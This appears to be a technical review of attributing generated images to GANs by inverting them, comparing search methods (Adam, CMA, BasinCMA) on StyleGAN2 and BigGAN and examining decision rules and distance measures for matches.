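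Adam reduces this problem by scaling the step for each latent number separately. This helps less when the weak direction mixes many latent numbers, as it generally does in a real network.

Uniform stretching also matters over longer distances. If all stretch factors were equal everywhere, the generator would preserve the length of every path, and a straight line between two codes would give the shortest route between their images that stays within the generator's range. Without this constraint, the line between the codes of two similar faces may pass through very different images. The error then rises along that line, and the search can get stuck. The constraint discourages these detours but cannot rule out local minima, because a surface can keep all its lengths and still curl up, like a rolled sheet of paper.

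In practice, the stretch factors in StyleGAN2 are closer together than in StyleGAN but not equal. Karras and colleagues also report perceptual path length, a measure from the StyleGAN paper that is lower when images change more smoothly. They move a random w a ten-thousandth of the way towards another, compute the LPIPS distance between the images before and after the move, and divide it by the square of that fraction. The path length is the average over many such pairs.

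| Training images | StyleGAN | StyleGAN2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 212.1 | 145.0 | −32% |
| Cars (LSUN Car) | 1,484.5 | 415.5 | −72% |
| Cats (LSUN Cat) | 924 | 439 | −52% |
| Churches (LSUN Church) | 742 | 342 | −54% |
| Horses (LSUN Horse) | 1,405 | 338 | −76% |

These values are for whole images. The figure for StyleGAN2 faces falls to 129.4 if the calculation uses only the centre of each image, according to the notes Karras and colleagues released with their code.

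Both the regulariser and StyleGAN2's different architecture contribute to the improvement. In one comparison of face generators, adding connections that carry the output of each resolution directly into the final image reduced the path length from 265 to 169. In two variants of the face generator that normalised the layers in other ways, removing the regulariser raised the path length from 162.6 to 394.9 and from 217.1 to 394.4.

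The regulariser works only during training, so an analyst cannot apply it to a finished generator. For cars and other varied subjects, Karras and colleagues found a trade-off between smoothness and FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones as a group. Developers who care only about FID may therefore leave the regulariser out, which could make their generators harder to invert.

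### Reconstructions of generated and real images

To test attribution, Karras and colleagues projected into each generator both its own images and real photographs from its training set. They did this for faces and cars with both StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, using the same search settings throughout, and computed the LPIPS distance between each image and its reconstruction.

StyleGAN2 reproduced its own images almost perfectly, but its reconstructions of real photographs visibly differed from the photographs. The original StyleGAN's reconstructions of its own images were often reasonably close, but the backgrounds in particular were wrong.

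The paper plots the distances in four histograms, one for each combination of generator and subject, with generated images in blue and real ones in orange on an axis from 0 to 0.5. A threshold can separate the two groups only if the distances for generated images lie below those for real ones. For StyleGAN2, Karras and colleagues judge the separation good enough to attribute generated images to the network "almost unambiguously". The first version of the paper, from December 2019, lacked the word "almost". They made a similar change to the abstract, which originally said they could "reliably detect" whether a particular network generated an image. That wording is still on NVIDIA's page for the paper. In the 2020 conference version, they claim only to attribute a generated image to a particular network.

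The histograms have no numbers on the vertical axis, and the paper does not give the number of images in them, a threshold, or a rate of false matches or misses. Readers can see how far the groups separate but cannot calculate how often the test would fail. The number of images matters because, even if the groups had not overlapped, a test on 100 photographs would be compatible with a false match rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence. The code released by Karras and colleagues includes commands for projecting both kinds of image, so others can repeat the experiment and count the errors.

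The choice of photographs probably makes the test harder, because the generator was trained on them. New photographs of faces or cars should be at least as far from what it can generate. The experiment shows that StyleGAN2 reproduces its own images better than photographs. It doesn't show that StyleGAN2 reproduces them better than images from another network trained on the same faces, because it included no images from other generators.

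The large errors on the original StyleGAN's own images come from the search. Karras and colleagues conclude that the mapping from W to images is too complex for the search to succeed reliably. A threshold low enough to exclude photographs would therefore miss some of StyleGAN's own images. Their experiment used only one search method, and other settings or more restarts might do better on StyleGAN. It also compared complete generators, so it cannot separate path length regularisation's contribution to the improvement from that of the other changes.

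In the first version of the paper, Karras and colleagues also argued that projection has no reason to become less effective as generated images improve, whereas classifiers may have fewer flaws to detect. StyleGAN2 supports this to some extent, since it makes better images than StyleGAN and is easier to invert. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues expect attribution to become harder as generators improve. The two views concern different parts of the reconstruction error. A smoother generator is easier to search, which lowers the error for its own images. The error for other images falls when a generator models real images more completely, because it can then produce closer matches to photographs. The first effect was clearly larger from StyleGAN to StyleGAN2, but a later generator could model real images more completely without becoming easier to search.

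## How is an image projected into BigGAN, and what comes back?

Published results for BigGAN conflict. *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images* (Pividori, Grinblat and Uzal, 2019) reproduced BigGAN's own images almost exactly but photographs only loosely, and a test of origin depends on that difference. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) used a different search on a larger version of BigGAN and found nearly equal average errors for generated images and photographs. This search left large errors even on images that BigGAN itself had made.

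### Why the search is harder than in StyleGAN2

An analyst must find both the class and z, and the error surface is rough. Pividori and colleagues first tried to minimise MSE alone, but the search often got stuck before it recovered the codes of generated images. In *Transforming and Projecting Images into Class-conditional Generative Networks*, Huh, Zhang and colleagues (2020) likewise found that searches guided only by gradients often end in poor local minima. They suggest that the latent space may be smooth locally but not globally.

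BigGAN also responds very unevenly to changes in its inputs. Wang and Ponce treated the 128 numbers of z and the 128 numbers of the class vector as one code and measured the stretch factors around many codes. The largest factor was more than a thousand times the smallest, and 10 of the 256 directions accounted for 99% of the sum of the squared factors. For a StyleGAN2 face generator searched in W, it took 153 of 512 directions to reach 99%. BigGAN has no mapping network and predates path length regularisation.

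ImageNet photographs are also hard to project because their objects vary in position and size. Huh and colleagues ran an object detector over 10,000 real and generated images. Most objects in ImageNet are near the centre, but a good number are not. BigGAN rarely places an object off-centre, and its objects vary less in size. It may therefore be unable to reproduce a photograph of a dog in a corner, even if it generates dogs well. This makes photographs harder to edit, but it helps a test for generated images by raising the errors of real ones. The unknown class and the rough error surface harm the test because they can also raise the errors of generated images.

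### 1,000 generated images and 1,000 photographs

Pividori and colleagues used the BigGAN that generates images 128 pixels wide. They searched for the z that minimises

‖x − G(z)‖² + λ_feat ‖C(x) − C(G(z))‖² − λ₁ log P(z)

The first term compares pixels. In the second, C(x) is the activations of image x in one layer of InceptionV3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. This term changes little under small shifts but is sensitive to changes in edges and textures, and in their experiments it gave the search better gradients than pixels alone. The third term is a likelihood penalty, in which P(z) is the probability density of z under BigGAN's normal distribution. It works like Bora and colleagues' penalty on ‖z‖².

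To check that the search worked, they first inverted 1,000 images that BigGAN had generated, and called the remaining error "insignificant". They then inverted 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. The reconstructions showed related scenes but differed substantially from the originals.

They conclude that BigGAN cannot represent these photographs from any z, since the same search works on generated images. This is plausible but not certain, because a search that finds exact codes may still miss the best approximate ones. The difference hardly matters for testing whether an image was generated, since photographs have high errors either way.

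The treatment of the class matters more, because BigGAN needs a class label and Pividori and colleagues don't explain how they set it. If they gave the search the true class of each generated image, they had an easier task than an analyst who has to work out the class. They also show the errors only in a plot, without a threshold or a count of overlapping cases. They report equivalent results for ProGAN on faces and for a small GAN trained on 32-pixel images.

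### The search after the first dense layer

Pividori and colleagues wanted close copies of photographs, so they added a second step. They split the generator into two parts:

G(z) = G₂(G₁(z)), with G₁(z) = W₁z + b₁

G₁ is the first dense layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and G₂ is the rest of the network. G₁ has ten to a hundred times as many outputs as z has numbers, but in normal use these outputs always lie in a flat subspace with no more dimensions than z. So G₂ never receives most of the combinations it could process.

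The first step finds the best code, z*, as before. The second holds z* fixed and searches for a displacement δ that minimises

L(x, G₂(G₁(z*) + δ)) + λ₂‖δ‖₁

where L combines the pixel and feature terms from above and ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in δ. This penalty favours displacements in which most values are zero, so the search changes as few of the layer's outputs as it can.

The two-pixel generator G(z) = (z, 2z) shows why this works so well. Its closest match to the image (2, 1) is (0.8, 1.6), at z = 0.8, with a squared error of 1.8. No z produces (2, 1) exactly, but if the search can also add a displacement δ to the output, z = 0.8 with δ = (1.2, −0.6) does.

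In BigGAN, the second step reduced the reconstruction errors of photographs to about the level of generated images. This is good for editing, but an analyst who started from the dense layer would find close matches for photographs and generated images alike, and so could not use the error to tell them apart. Checking whether the reconstruction looks natural would not help either, because Pividori and colleagues moved gradually from the first reconstruction to the second and got plausible images all the way, although BigGAN can make only the first of them from a z.

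The size of δ might still separate the groups, since an image BigGAN made needs no displacement if the first step succeeds. But a generated image would also need one if the first step got stuck. Pividori and colleagues did not test whether the size of δ separates the groups.

They also prove that the contrast would disappear in z itself if the generator were perfect. The set of images a generator cannot make has probability zero under the generator's own distribution. If that distribution equals the distribution of real images, the set also has probability zero among real images, so almost every photograph has an exact code. Inversion can therefore tell BigGAN's images from photographs only because BigGAN models photographs imperfectly.

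### CMA and BasinCMA

Huh and colleagues also wanted to edit photographs, and compared several ways to search a 256-pixel BigGAN with a z of 128 numbers. They minimised the average absolute pixel difference plus ten times the LPIPS distance. They kept each value in z between −2 and 2, which matches a common truncation setting. An object detector drew a box around the main object, and pixels outside the box counted 0.3 times as much as those inside. A test of whether an image was generated should give the background full weight, because it can contain the clearest mismatch.

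The main improvement was covariance matrix adaptation (CMA), a search method that needs no gradients. CMA maintains a normal distribution over z, initially with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. In each round it draws a set of codes from this distribution and computes their errors. It then moves the distribution towards the better codes and stretches it in their direction. CMA explores widely but is slow to refine a code that is already close to a solution.

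BasinCMA combines it with Adam. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a set of codes z from the distribution and give each one the same starting class vector.
2. Improve every code and its class vector with 30 Adam updates.
3. Compute the error that each code has now reached.
4. Move and reshape the distribution according to these errors.

There are 30 rounds. In the last one, each code gets 300 Adam updates instead of 30, and the program keeps the best result.

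The one-pixel generator G(z) = z³ − 3z shows why it helps to improve the codes before comparing them. The examined image is again 18, whose code is z = 3. The squared error is 256 at z = −1 and about 395 at z = 1.2, so plain CMA would rank −1 higher, although it is the local minimum where a search gets stuck. BasinCMA compares the codes after gradient updates. With enough updates, the code that started at 1.2 reaches 3 and has zero error, while the one that started at −1 still has an error of 256, so BasinCMA would rank 1.2 higher.

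Huh and colleagues tested the methods on 160 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 16 broad categories. They ran 18 searches per photograph, gave each search the correct class, and measured the errors only inside the box around the object. The LPIPS values below use features from AlexNet, a small classification network, and the pixel error is based on squared differences.

| Search method | LPIPS, average of 18 | LPIPS, best of 18 | Pixel error, best of 18 |
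|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| L-BFGS (another gradient method) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| CMA | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| CMA, then Adam | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| BasinCMA | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| BasinCMA with position and size | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

An average BasinCMA search scored better on LPIPS than the best of 18 Adam searches. BasinCMA took about 10 minutes per photograph on one graphics card, compared with 5 for Adam, but giving Adam more updates made little difference.

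They also trained an encoder on 10 million generated images to supply starting codes. For photographs, the encoder made BasinCMA about 40% faster but no more accurate. It might help more in testing whether an image was generated, because that depends on finding the codes of generated images, which the encoder was trained on, but none of these studies tried this.

### Searching for the class

BigGAN's class vector c comes from a learned table with one entry for each of the 1,000 classes. Because a search can move in small steps between these vectors but not between labels, Huh and colleagues used a separate classifier to predict the class, started from the matching vector, and then adjusted c along with z. They used a much lower learning rate for c (0.0001) than for z (0.05). CMA did not improve the search over c, perhaps because most points far from any class vector are not meaningful inputs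 to the generator.

They compared four ways to choose the starting vector, using Adam and keeping the best of 18 searches:

- Random numbers gave an LPIPS distance of 0.69.
- The vector of a random class gave 0.40.
- The vector of the predicted class gave 0.33.
- The vector of the correct class also gave 0.33.

The classifier was wrong for 20% of the photographs, but Huh and colleagues think the search can recover if the predicted class is close enough to the true one. These figures are for photographs, which have a large error even with the correct class. A generated image has an exact match under its own class, so a wrong class could increase its error much more.

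Adjusting c freely also makes a match weaker evidence that BigGAN generated the image. Unless a user deliberately mixes classes, BigGAN receives one of 1,000 class vectors, so a reconstruction that needs a vector between them is not an image from normal use. An analyst could run a separate search for each of the classifier's top few guesses, with c fixed to that class. Trying all 1,000 classes would take about 83 hours per image at the speed of the Adam searches.

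### Searching for position and size

To cope with off-centre objects, Huh and colleagues also searched for a transformation of the image, made up of two shifts, two scale factors and a change in brightness. Adjusting these together with z and c was unstable, so they worked in two stages.

In the first stage, CMA samples candidate transformations. The program tests each one by running 30 Adam updates from random codes and measuring how closely the result matches the target. After 30 rounds, it fixes the transformation at the mean of CMA's distribution. The second stage is the BasinCMA search for z and c described above. Finding the transformation adds about 5 minutes per image.

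Searching for position and size reduced the best pixel error from 0.43 to 0.35, but raised the best AlexNet LPIPS distance from 0.26 to 0.31. The LPIPS distance computed with features from VGG, a larger network, fell slightly, from 0.49 to 0.46. Searching for brightness changed little.

An unaltered BigGAN image needs no transformation, so a first test can leave this stage out. The stage may be useful if someone has shifted or resized a generated image, although Huh and colleagues did not test that. It also lets BigGAN match photographs more closely, at least in their pixels.

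### Photographs that BigGAN cannot copy

The search failed on photographs that were unusual, complicated, rotated or heavily occluded. Huh and colleagues attribute this to BigGAN not having learned to generate such images. Errors tended to be highest for objects with delicate structures and for classes that vary a lot. In a test of whether an image was generated, these failures are correct results, because the photographs are real. False matches are more likely for photographs of ordinary, centred objects in classes that BigGAN models well, because the search is more likely to match them closely.

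Photographs from outside ImageNet were only slightly harder to copy. On COCO, another photograph collection, Adam's best VGG-based LPIPS distance was 0.56, compared with 0.51 on ImageNet.

For editing, Huh and colleagues then fine-tuned BigGAN, changing its weights until the loss for the photograph fell below 0.1, which took about a minute. A test of whether BigGAN generated an image has to omit this step, because the fine-tuned network is no longer the generator being tested.

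### Photographs in StyleGAN2's Z

Huh and colleagues also used BasinCMA to project photographs into the Z space of two StyleGAN2 generators, one for 512-pixel cars and one for 1,024-pixel faces. Adam on its own often found a good code for the face generator, whose training images are carefully aligned, but for cars often only BasinCMA did.

They contrast this with the usual search in what they call the w⁺ space, which they say has 699,536 dimensions for 512-pixel images. That total equals the 512 numbers of a single w plus all the values in the noise maps, so their w⁺ is the space that Karras and colleagues search, not W+ as defined earlier. A search in Z is much less able to copy outside images.

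Huh and colleagues show only pictures for StyleGAN2, and all of them start from photographs. They did not report errors for generated images in either BigGAN or StyleGAN2. Their work shows how to improve the search, but it does not measure how much the errors differ between photographs and generated images.

### A direct comparison at 256 pixels

Wang and Ponce did invert both groups, to test a change to BasinCMA that helps Adam with directions that mix many latent numbers. They found the sensitive directions are similar throughout BigGAN's latent space, so they computed an average set once and rotated the coordinates to line up with it. After the rotation, each number Adam adjusts corresponds to one direction.

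They used 200 to 300 images for each combination of generator and image source. For each image, they ran the search from four random starts and kept the lowest LPIPS distance. For the face generators, they used Adam without CMA.

| Generator | Examined images | Average LPIPS, ordinary search | Average LPIPS, rotated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | Its own | 0.195 | 0.144 |
| BigGAN-deep | ImageNet photographs | 0.189 | 0.162 |
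| StyleGAN, faces | Its own | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| StyleGAN, faces | FFHQ photographs | 0.236 | 0.231 |
| ProGAN, faces | Its own | 0.027 | 0.045 |
| ProGAN, faces | CelebA photographs | 0.207 | 0.179 |

The table in the paper's appendix labels the second generator StyleGAN, but the caption of the matching figure labels it StyleGAN2. Both face generators reproduced their own images far more closely than they reproduced photographs.

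With the ordinary search, BigGAN's own images had a slightly higher average error than photographs, though the difference is within the margin of error. Since an exact code exists for each generated image, nearly all of their average error of 0.195 must be due to the search. The rotation reduced the error more for generated images than for photographs and left a difference of 0.018 between the two averages.

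That gap is small compared with the differences between individual images. The standard error of each average is 0.003, which for 200 to 300 images implies a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.05. If the errors in both groups were normally distributed with this spread, the best threshold would misclassify about four images in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. This is a rough calculation from published averages, and Wang and Ponce did not set out to test whether an image was generated.

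The result is hard to reconcile with the insignificant errors that Pividori and colleagues report. Their BigGAN was smaller, they compared InceptionV3 features instead of LPIPS, and they may have supplied the correct class. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear which matters. At the least, a method that works on the 128-pixel BigGAN needs to be tested again on images generated by a larger version before anyone relies on it there.

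### Later searches with a predicted class

In *StyleGAN-XL*, Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) inverted 5,000 ImageNet photographs at 512 pixels, using 1,000 Adam updates and the LPIPS distance. BigGAN's reconstructions had an average MSE of 0.10, so a typical pixel value was off by nearly a third of the full range. Their own generator, StyleGAN-XL, reached 0.06 on the same photographs. They searched z for BigGAN and W for StyleGAN-XL, so the difference may not be due to the generators alone. Still, it fits the concern that newer generators copy photographs more closely. They did not invert any generated images in this experiment.

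In *Spatially-Adaptive Multilayer Selection for GAN Inversion and Editing*, Parmar, Li and colleagues (2022) used a classifier to predict the class and, unlike Huh and colleagues, kept it fixed throughout the search in BigGAN-deep. This prevents the search from ending at a class between two real ones, but it also means a wrong prediction can't be corrected.

With the class fixed, the search could still give each block of the generator its own version of z and, for regions that were hard to copy, change the features inside the network directly. Penalties kept the versions of z similar and the feature changes small. The resulting copies of photographs were very close, so fixing the class does not preserve the contrast between photographs and generated images if the search can also change inputs or features at later layers.

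Parmar and colleagues show only pictures for BigGAN-deep, but their measurements for StyleGAN2 indicate the size of the effect. Across 1,000 photographs of cars, the average LPIPS distance was 0.34 in W, 0.24 in W+ and 0.16 with their method.

None of these BigGAN studies reports an error rate for using inversion to test where an image came from. Albright and McCloskey counted wrong attributions, as did Zhang and colleagues, but for other generators. Albright and McCloskey also point out that failed inversions are easy to see, so an analyst could reject an attribution based on one. Doing this with BigGAN would prevent some wrong attributions, but it would not establish where the image came from.

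## Which measure of reconstruction error decides whether an image is a match?

Inverting an image gives a reconstruction and an error, but an analyst needs a decision rule to tell whether an error of, say, 0.002 means the generator made the image. The published rules differ mainly in what else the analyst needs, such as other candidate generators or a reference model. The choice of distance also matters, because two distances can rank the same reconstructions in opposite order.

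### A fixed threshold

The simplest rule accepts an image as a match if its reconstruction error is below a fixed value t:

d(G(ẑ), x) < t

*How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?* (2024) uses this as its definition of attribution by inversion.

No single threshold t suits every test. The same reconstruction has four times the MSE if pixel values run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, because every difference doubles. A better search lowers the errors of the generator's own images, so a threshold set with a weaker search is then too high. An analyst must therefore set t separately for each generator, using the same search they will run on the questioned image.

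One way to set the threshold is to generate a batch of images with the model, invert them and look at their errors. *SPRINT* (2025), a related attribution method based on "secret pixel reconstruction", sets the threshold at the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of the scores for the model's own images. At the 95th percentile, the test misses about 5% of the model's images if later images resemble the batch. They may not if they have been compressed. Albright and McCloskey found that errors rise as JPEG compression gets stronger, so a threshold set on uncompressed images misses more of the compressed ones.

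This method needs no photographs and no images from other generators, which is convenient because nobody can collect images from every generator. But it leaves the rate of false matches unknown.

Albright and McCloskey warn that a quality threshold is hard to design even when the search works. They count one inversion of a 1,024-pixel ProGAN face as successful, although the reconstruction had slightly more closed lips than the original and a smaller reflection in the hair. A strict threshold could reject such a match, but loosening it would accept more images that the generator didn't make.

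### The smallest error among candidates

In a closed set, an analyst can choose the generator with the smallest error without using a threshold, as in the work of Albright and McCloskey and of Zhang and colleagues. Every candidate has to reproduce the same image, so a complicated image tends to raise all the errors together and may not change their order.

The rule requires a separate search for each candidate generator. With three candidates, Zhang and colleagues ran 54,000 searches for their 6,000 faces. Albright and McCloskey suggest first picking a candidate with a faster attribution method and inverting only that generator. This saves computation but removes the comparison between candidates.

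The errors must be on the same scale, so generators with different output ranges need normalising first, as Albright and McCloskey note. Tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that the searches should also be similarly constrained. The team applied the smallest-error rule to Stable Diffusion 2.0, a text-to-image diffusion model, paired first with StyleGAN2-ADA (a version of StyleGAN2 for small training sets) and then with another diffusion model. In both tests, the rule attributed all 200 images, 100 from each model, to Stable Diffusion.

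Wang and colleagues criticise the rule for assuming that the true source is among the candidates, but that cannot explain this result, because both models were candidates. A likelier explanation is that their search had more freedom with Stable Diffusion. For that model, they searched over the features that its decoder, the last part of the model, turns into an image. For StyleGAN2-ADA, they searched only over the random vector z, which is much smaller. As in W+, the extra freedom makes it easier to copy images the model did not generate, so Stable Diffusion may have the smallest error whatever the image's source.

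### Albright and McCloskey's score

The smallest-error rule ignores the margin. It treats errors of 0.002 and 0.018 the same way as errors of 0.002 and 0.0021, although the second case is nearly a tie. For two generators i and j with lowest errors Lᵢ and Lⱼ, Albright and McCloskey therefore compute a score:

S = (Lⱼ − Lᵢ) / (Lⱼ + Lᵢ)

If Lᵢ = 0.002 and Lⱼ = 0.018, then S = 0.016/0.020 = 0.8. For the near-tie, S is about 0.02. S is 1 if only generator i reproduces the image perfectly, −1 if only generator j does, and 0 if the errors are equal.

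Choosing i whenever S is above 0 selects the smallest error. An analyst can also set a stricter cut-off and leave close cases undecided. A cut-off of 0.5, for example, requires Lⱼ to be more than three times Lᵢ. Albright and McCloskey varied the cut-off in their experiments with handwritten digits to see how the rate of correct matches changes with the rate of false matches.

S depends only on the ratio of the errors. Errors of 0.02 and 0.18 also give 0.8, although both are ten times larger than before. A photograph can therefore get a high score if one generator reconstructs it badly and the other does much worse. Albright and McCloskey write that a confident attribution needs a very small error as well as a clear lead over the other generators. S measures only the lead, so in an open set the analyst still needs a threshold on Lᵢ.

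For more than two generators, the score compares each one with its closest rival:

Sᵢ = (min Lⱼ − Lᵢ) / (min Lⱼ + Lᵢ), with the minimum over all j other than i

Suppose we add a third generator, with an error of 0.006, to the example. The first generator's score falls from 0.8 to 0.5, although its reconstruction hasn't changed. The second generator scores −0.8 and the third −0.5. At most one generator can have a positive score.

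In Albright and McCloskey's tests on faces, SAGAN and SNGAN scored close to 1 on images they had generated. ProGAN, which was harder to invert, scored lower on its own images, sometimes below zero.

### Dividing by the error of a reference model

Wang and colleagues test a single generator without any rivals, so they need a threshold that works across different images. Plain images are easier to reconstruct than busy ones. A photograph of an empty sky may have a smaller error than a crowded street scene that the generator made itself, if the search is imperfect. To correct for this, they divide the error by that of a reference model Mᵣ, trained on different data:

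A′(M, x) = A(M, x) / A(Mᵣ, x)

The result, A′, is the calibrated error. Their default reference is a consistency model, a fast relative of diffusion models, trained on ImageNet.

They tried this on Stable Diffusion 2.0 with 20 pictures of Shiba dogs from the internet and 20 that the model generated from the prompt "A cute Shiba on the grass." A generated dog had an MSE of 0.0005 under Stable Diffusion and 0.022 under the reference model, so its calibrated error was about 0.023. For a dog from the internet, the errors were 0.0078 and 0.029, which gives about 0.27. Wang and colleagues show six more images with their raw and calibrated errors, from which the reference errors follow by division:

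| Origin | Error under Stable Diffusion | Reference error | Calibrated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.0005 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.0006 | about 0.036 | 0.017 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.0008 | about 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.0005 | about 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Internet | 0.0078 | 0.029 | 0.27 |
| Internet | 0.0038 | about 0.022 | 0.17 |
| Internet | 0.0019 | about 0.027 | 0.070 |
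| Internet | 0.0028 | about 0.010 | 0.28 |

As intended, calibration moves the last picture from the third-highest error to the highest, because the reference model reconstructed it easily. But calibration can also narrow the gap. The first internet picture's error is about 16 times that of the first generated dog before calibration and about 12 times afterwards, because the internet picture was slightly harder for the reference model to reconstruct. For these eight images, a threshold on the raw error would work just as well.

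Across all 40 images, calibration raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.5%. False matches fell from seven to three and misses from three to two. The improvement is plausible, but it amounts to five images. Three false matches among 20 images are compatible with a true false-match rate of about 3% to 38%.

The calibrated error is closely related to Albright and McCloskey's score. If the reference model takes the place of generator j, then

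S = (1 − A′) / (1 + A′)

so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. The first generated dog would score 0.96 and the first internet picture 0.58. The calibrated error therefore has the same weakness as S, in that an image can get a low value because the reference model copies it unusually badly. If the search in the reference model had got stuck on the internet picture and returned 0.29 instead of 0.029, the calibrated error would have been 0.027, almost as low as the generated dog's.

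Measuring complexity without a search avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues also tried the image's two-dimensional entropy, which is higher when pixel values are less predictable. In a test with StyleGAN2-ADA, calibrating with either entropy or the consistency model gave 97.0% accuracy, compared with 96.0% using Stable Diffusion as the reference and 95.0% using StyleGAN-XL. These differences are small, and without an uncalibrated result for the same test, it is unclear how much calibration helped.

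### The Grubbs test

Wang and colleagues set their threshold with a Grubbs test, a standard check for outliers. They generate N = 100 images with the examined model, invert them, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the calibrated errors. A new image counts as a match if

(A′ − μ)/σ < (N − 1)/√N · √(t² / (N − 2 + t²))

Here α is 0.05, and t is the value that a t-distributed variable with N − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α/N. For N = 100, t is about 3.39 and the right-hand side about 3.21. The test therefore accepts every image whose calibrated error is less than 3.21 standard deviations above the mean for the model's own images.

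The four Stable Diffusion images in the table have a mean of 0.021 and a standard deviation of about 0.006. If 100 generated images had this mean and standard deviation, the threshold would be 0.021 + 3.21 × 0.006, or about 0.040. It would accept all four generated images and reject all four from the internet.

Wang and colleagues describe their null hypothesis as "x is a non-belonging of M", meaning that the model did not make the image. But their formula does not test that hypothesis, because its mean, standard deviation and N all come from the model's own images. If it did, α would limit the probability of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis, which is the rate of false matches.

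*Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, states the test's null hypothesis as the data containing no outliers, which here means that the new image belongs with the model's own. LibreTexts' *Appendix 07*, a table of critical values, defines α as the probability of incorrectly rejecting the suspected outlier. An incorrect rejection here means missing an image that the model generated, so the threshold controls misses, not false matches.

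A threshold of 0.040 gives no false matches in a hypothetical set of photographs whose calibrated errors are all near 0.2, but nearly every photograph is a false match in a set whose errors are near 0.03. The threshold is the same for both sets because it was chosen without using the photographs.

The published results are consistent with this interpretation. In the tests with 100 generated images and 100 others, the method misses 3 to 5 of the generated images and wrongly matches 0 to 26 of the others, depending on the model, the other images and the distance measure.

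The steady rate of misses is still higher than the formula predicts. The formula applies α = 0.05 to the most extreme of 100 values and divides by N because any of them could be the outlier. If the errors were normally distributed, a single new image from the model would exceed the threshold only about once in a thousand times, but the observed rate is 30 to 50 times as high. Either the errors have a long upper tail, as they would if some searches got stuck, or the experiments set the threshold differently from the printed formula.

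The test assumes roughly normal data, so a long tail is a problem. NIST also warns that a single grossly inaccurate value can distort the mean and standard deviation. Suppose the search gets stuck on one of the 100 generated images and returns a calibrated error of 0.3, while the other 99 keep the mean and standard deviation from above. The threshold then rises from 0.040 to about 0.115, and the internet picture with a calibrated error of 0.070 becomes a false match. The 95th percentile would barely move, so a percentile threshold like the one in *SPRINT* seems safer.

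To control false matches, an analyst needs errors from photographs and other generators as well. Even then, the result holds only for images like those in the sample. How often a match is correct also depends on how common the model's images are among those examined. *SPRINT* gives the formula:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where π is the share of examined images that the model made, TPR is the share of those that the test accepts, and FPR is the share of all other images that it accepts. With a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 2%, 98% of matches are correct if the model made half of the images. If it made one in a hundred, only about 33% are.

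### MSE, LPIPS, mean absolute error and SSIM

Wang and colleagues compared four distances on a StyleGAN2-ADA generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide. For each distance, they tested 100 generated images and 100 training photographs.

| Distance | False matches | Misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2 | 4 | 97.0% |
| LPIPS | 4 | 4 | 96.0% |
| Mean absolute error | 7 | 4 | 94.5% |
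| SSIM | 26 | 3 | 85.5% |

MSE and LPIPS differ by only two images, too few to rank them, but SSIM is clearly worse. The number of misses hardly changes between measures, because each measure's threshold is set using the model's own images. A worse measure therefore produces more false matches.

The search minimised the same distance that the experiment was testing, so a distance may have performed poorly because it guided the search badly, even if it compares finished reconstructions well. An analyst could search with one distance and use another to decide whether the image is a match, but this experiment did not test that.

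Each distance overlooks different things:

- **MSE** ignores where the differences are and what they mean. If 1% of the pixels are off by 0.2, the MSE rises by only 0.0004, even if those pixels are the lips of a portrait.
- **Mean absolute error** averages the sizes of the differences without squaring them, so it also ignores whether they are concentrated. One pixel that is off by 1 counts as much as 100 pixels that are each off by 0.01. Under MSE, it counts 100 times as much.
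- **SSIM** (structural similarity) compares average brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows. It can give a high similarity despite a moderate change in brightness if the pattern stays the same.
- **LPIPS** ignores differences that barely affect the features of its vision network, and it averages over positions, so a small local mismatch has little weight.

Albright and McCloskey tried minimising absolute differences, hoping to concentrate the remaining error in fewer pixels, but saw no significant benefit for attribution.

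MSE handles fine texture poorly. Suppose the brightness in a patch of hair varies around its average with variance v. A smooth patch with the right average has an MSE of v, while a patch with equally strong but unrelated texture has an MSE of 2v, although it looks much more like hair. MSE can therefore rank a StyleGAN2 reconstruction with the right w but the wrong noise below a blurred copy from another generator. LPIPS tolerates such differences better. Fine texture matters less in the tiny images of CIFAR-10, so the comparison by Wang and colleagues may not apply to 1,024-pixel faces.

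LPIPS can use different layers of its network, and *AEROBLADE* compares them on reconstructions from the autoencoders of diffusion models. The second layer alone separated real from generated images best. With higher layers, the errors fell for real images and rose for generated ones, so the two groups overlapped more. Higher layers also made it harder to tell some of the autoencoders apart. It is an open question whether the second layer is also best for GANs.

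### Features from Inception-V3

Zhang and colleagues measure distance with Inception-V3, the classification network that Pividori and colleagues also used. They resize both images to 299 × 299 pixels, pass them through the early part of the network, and compare the resulting features:

d = ‖f(x) − f(G(z))‖₂

Here f(x) is a grid of 35 × 35 positions with 288 features each, or 352,800 numbers. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two grids.

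The distance used to measure reconstruction error needed stable gradients and a smooth error surface, so that the search could follow it. It also needed to capture the content of an image and reflect human perception as far as possible. The method uses a network layer called Mixed_5d, which balances abstract content against detail. Every generator's images pass through the same network at the same size, so the errors are comparable between generators.

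The researchers also asked people which generator's reconstructions looked most like a given generated face. Among 631 faces with at least three votes, the majority and the algorithm both picked the correct generator for 592. The algorithm alone was right for 37, and both were wrong for two. The distance mostly matched human judgement, but people were only choosing among three generators, not deciding whether any of them was a match.

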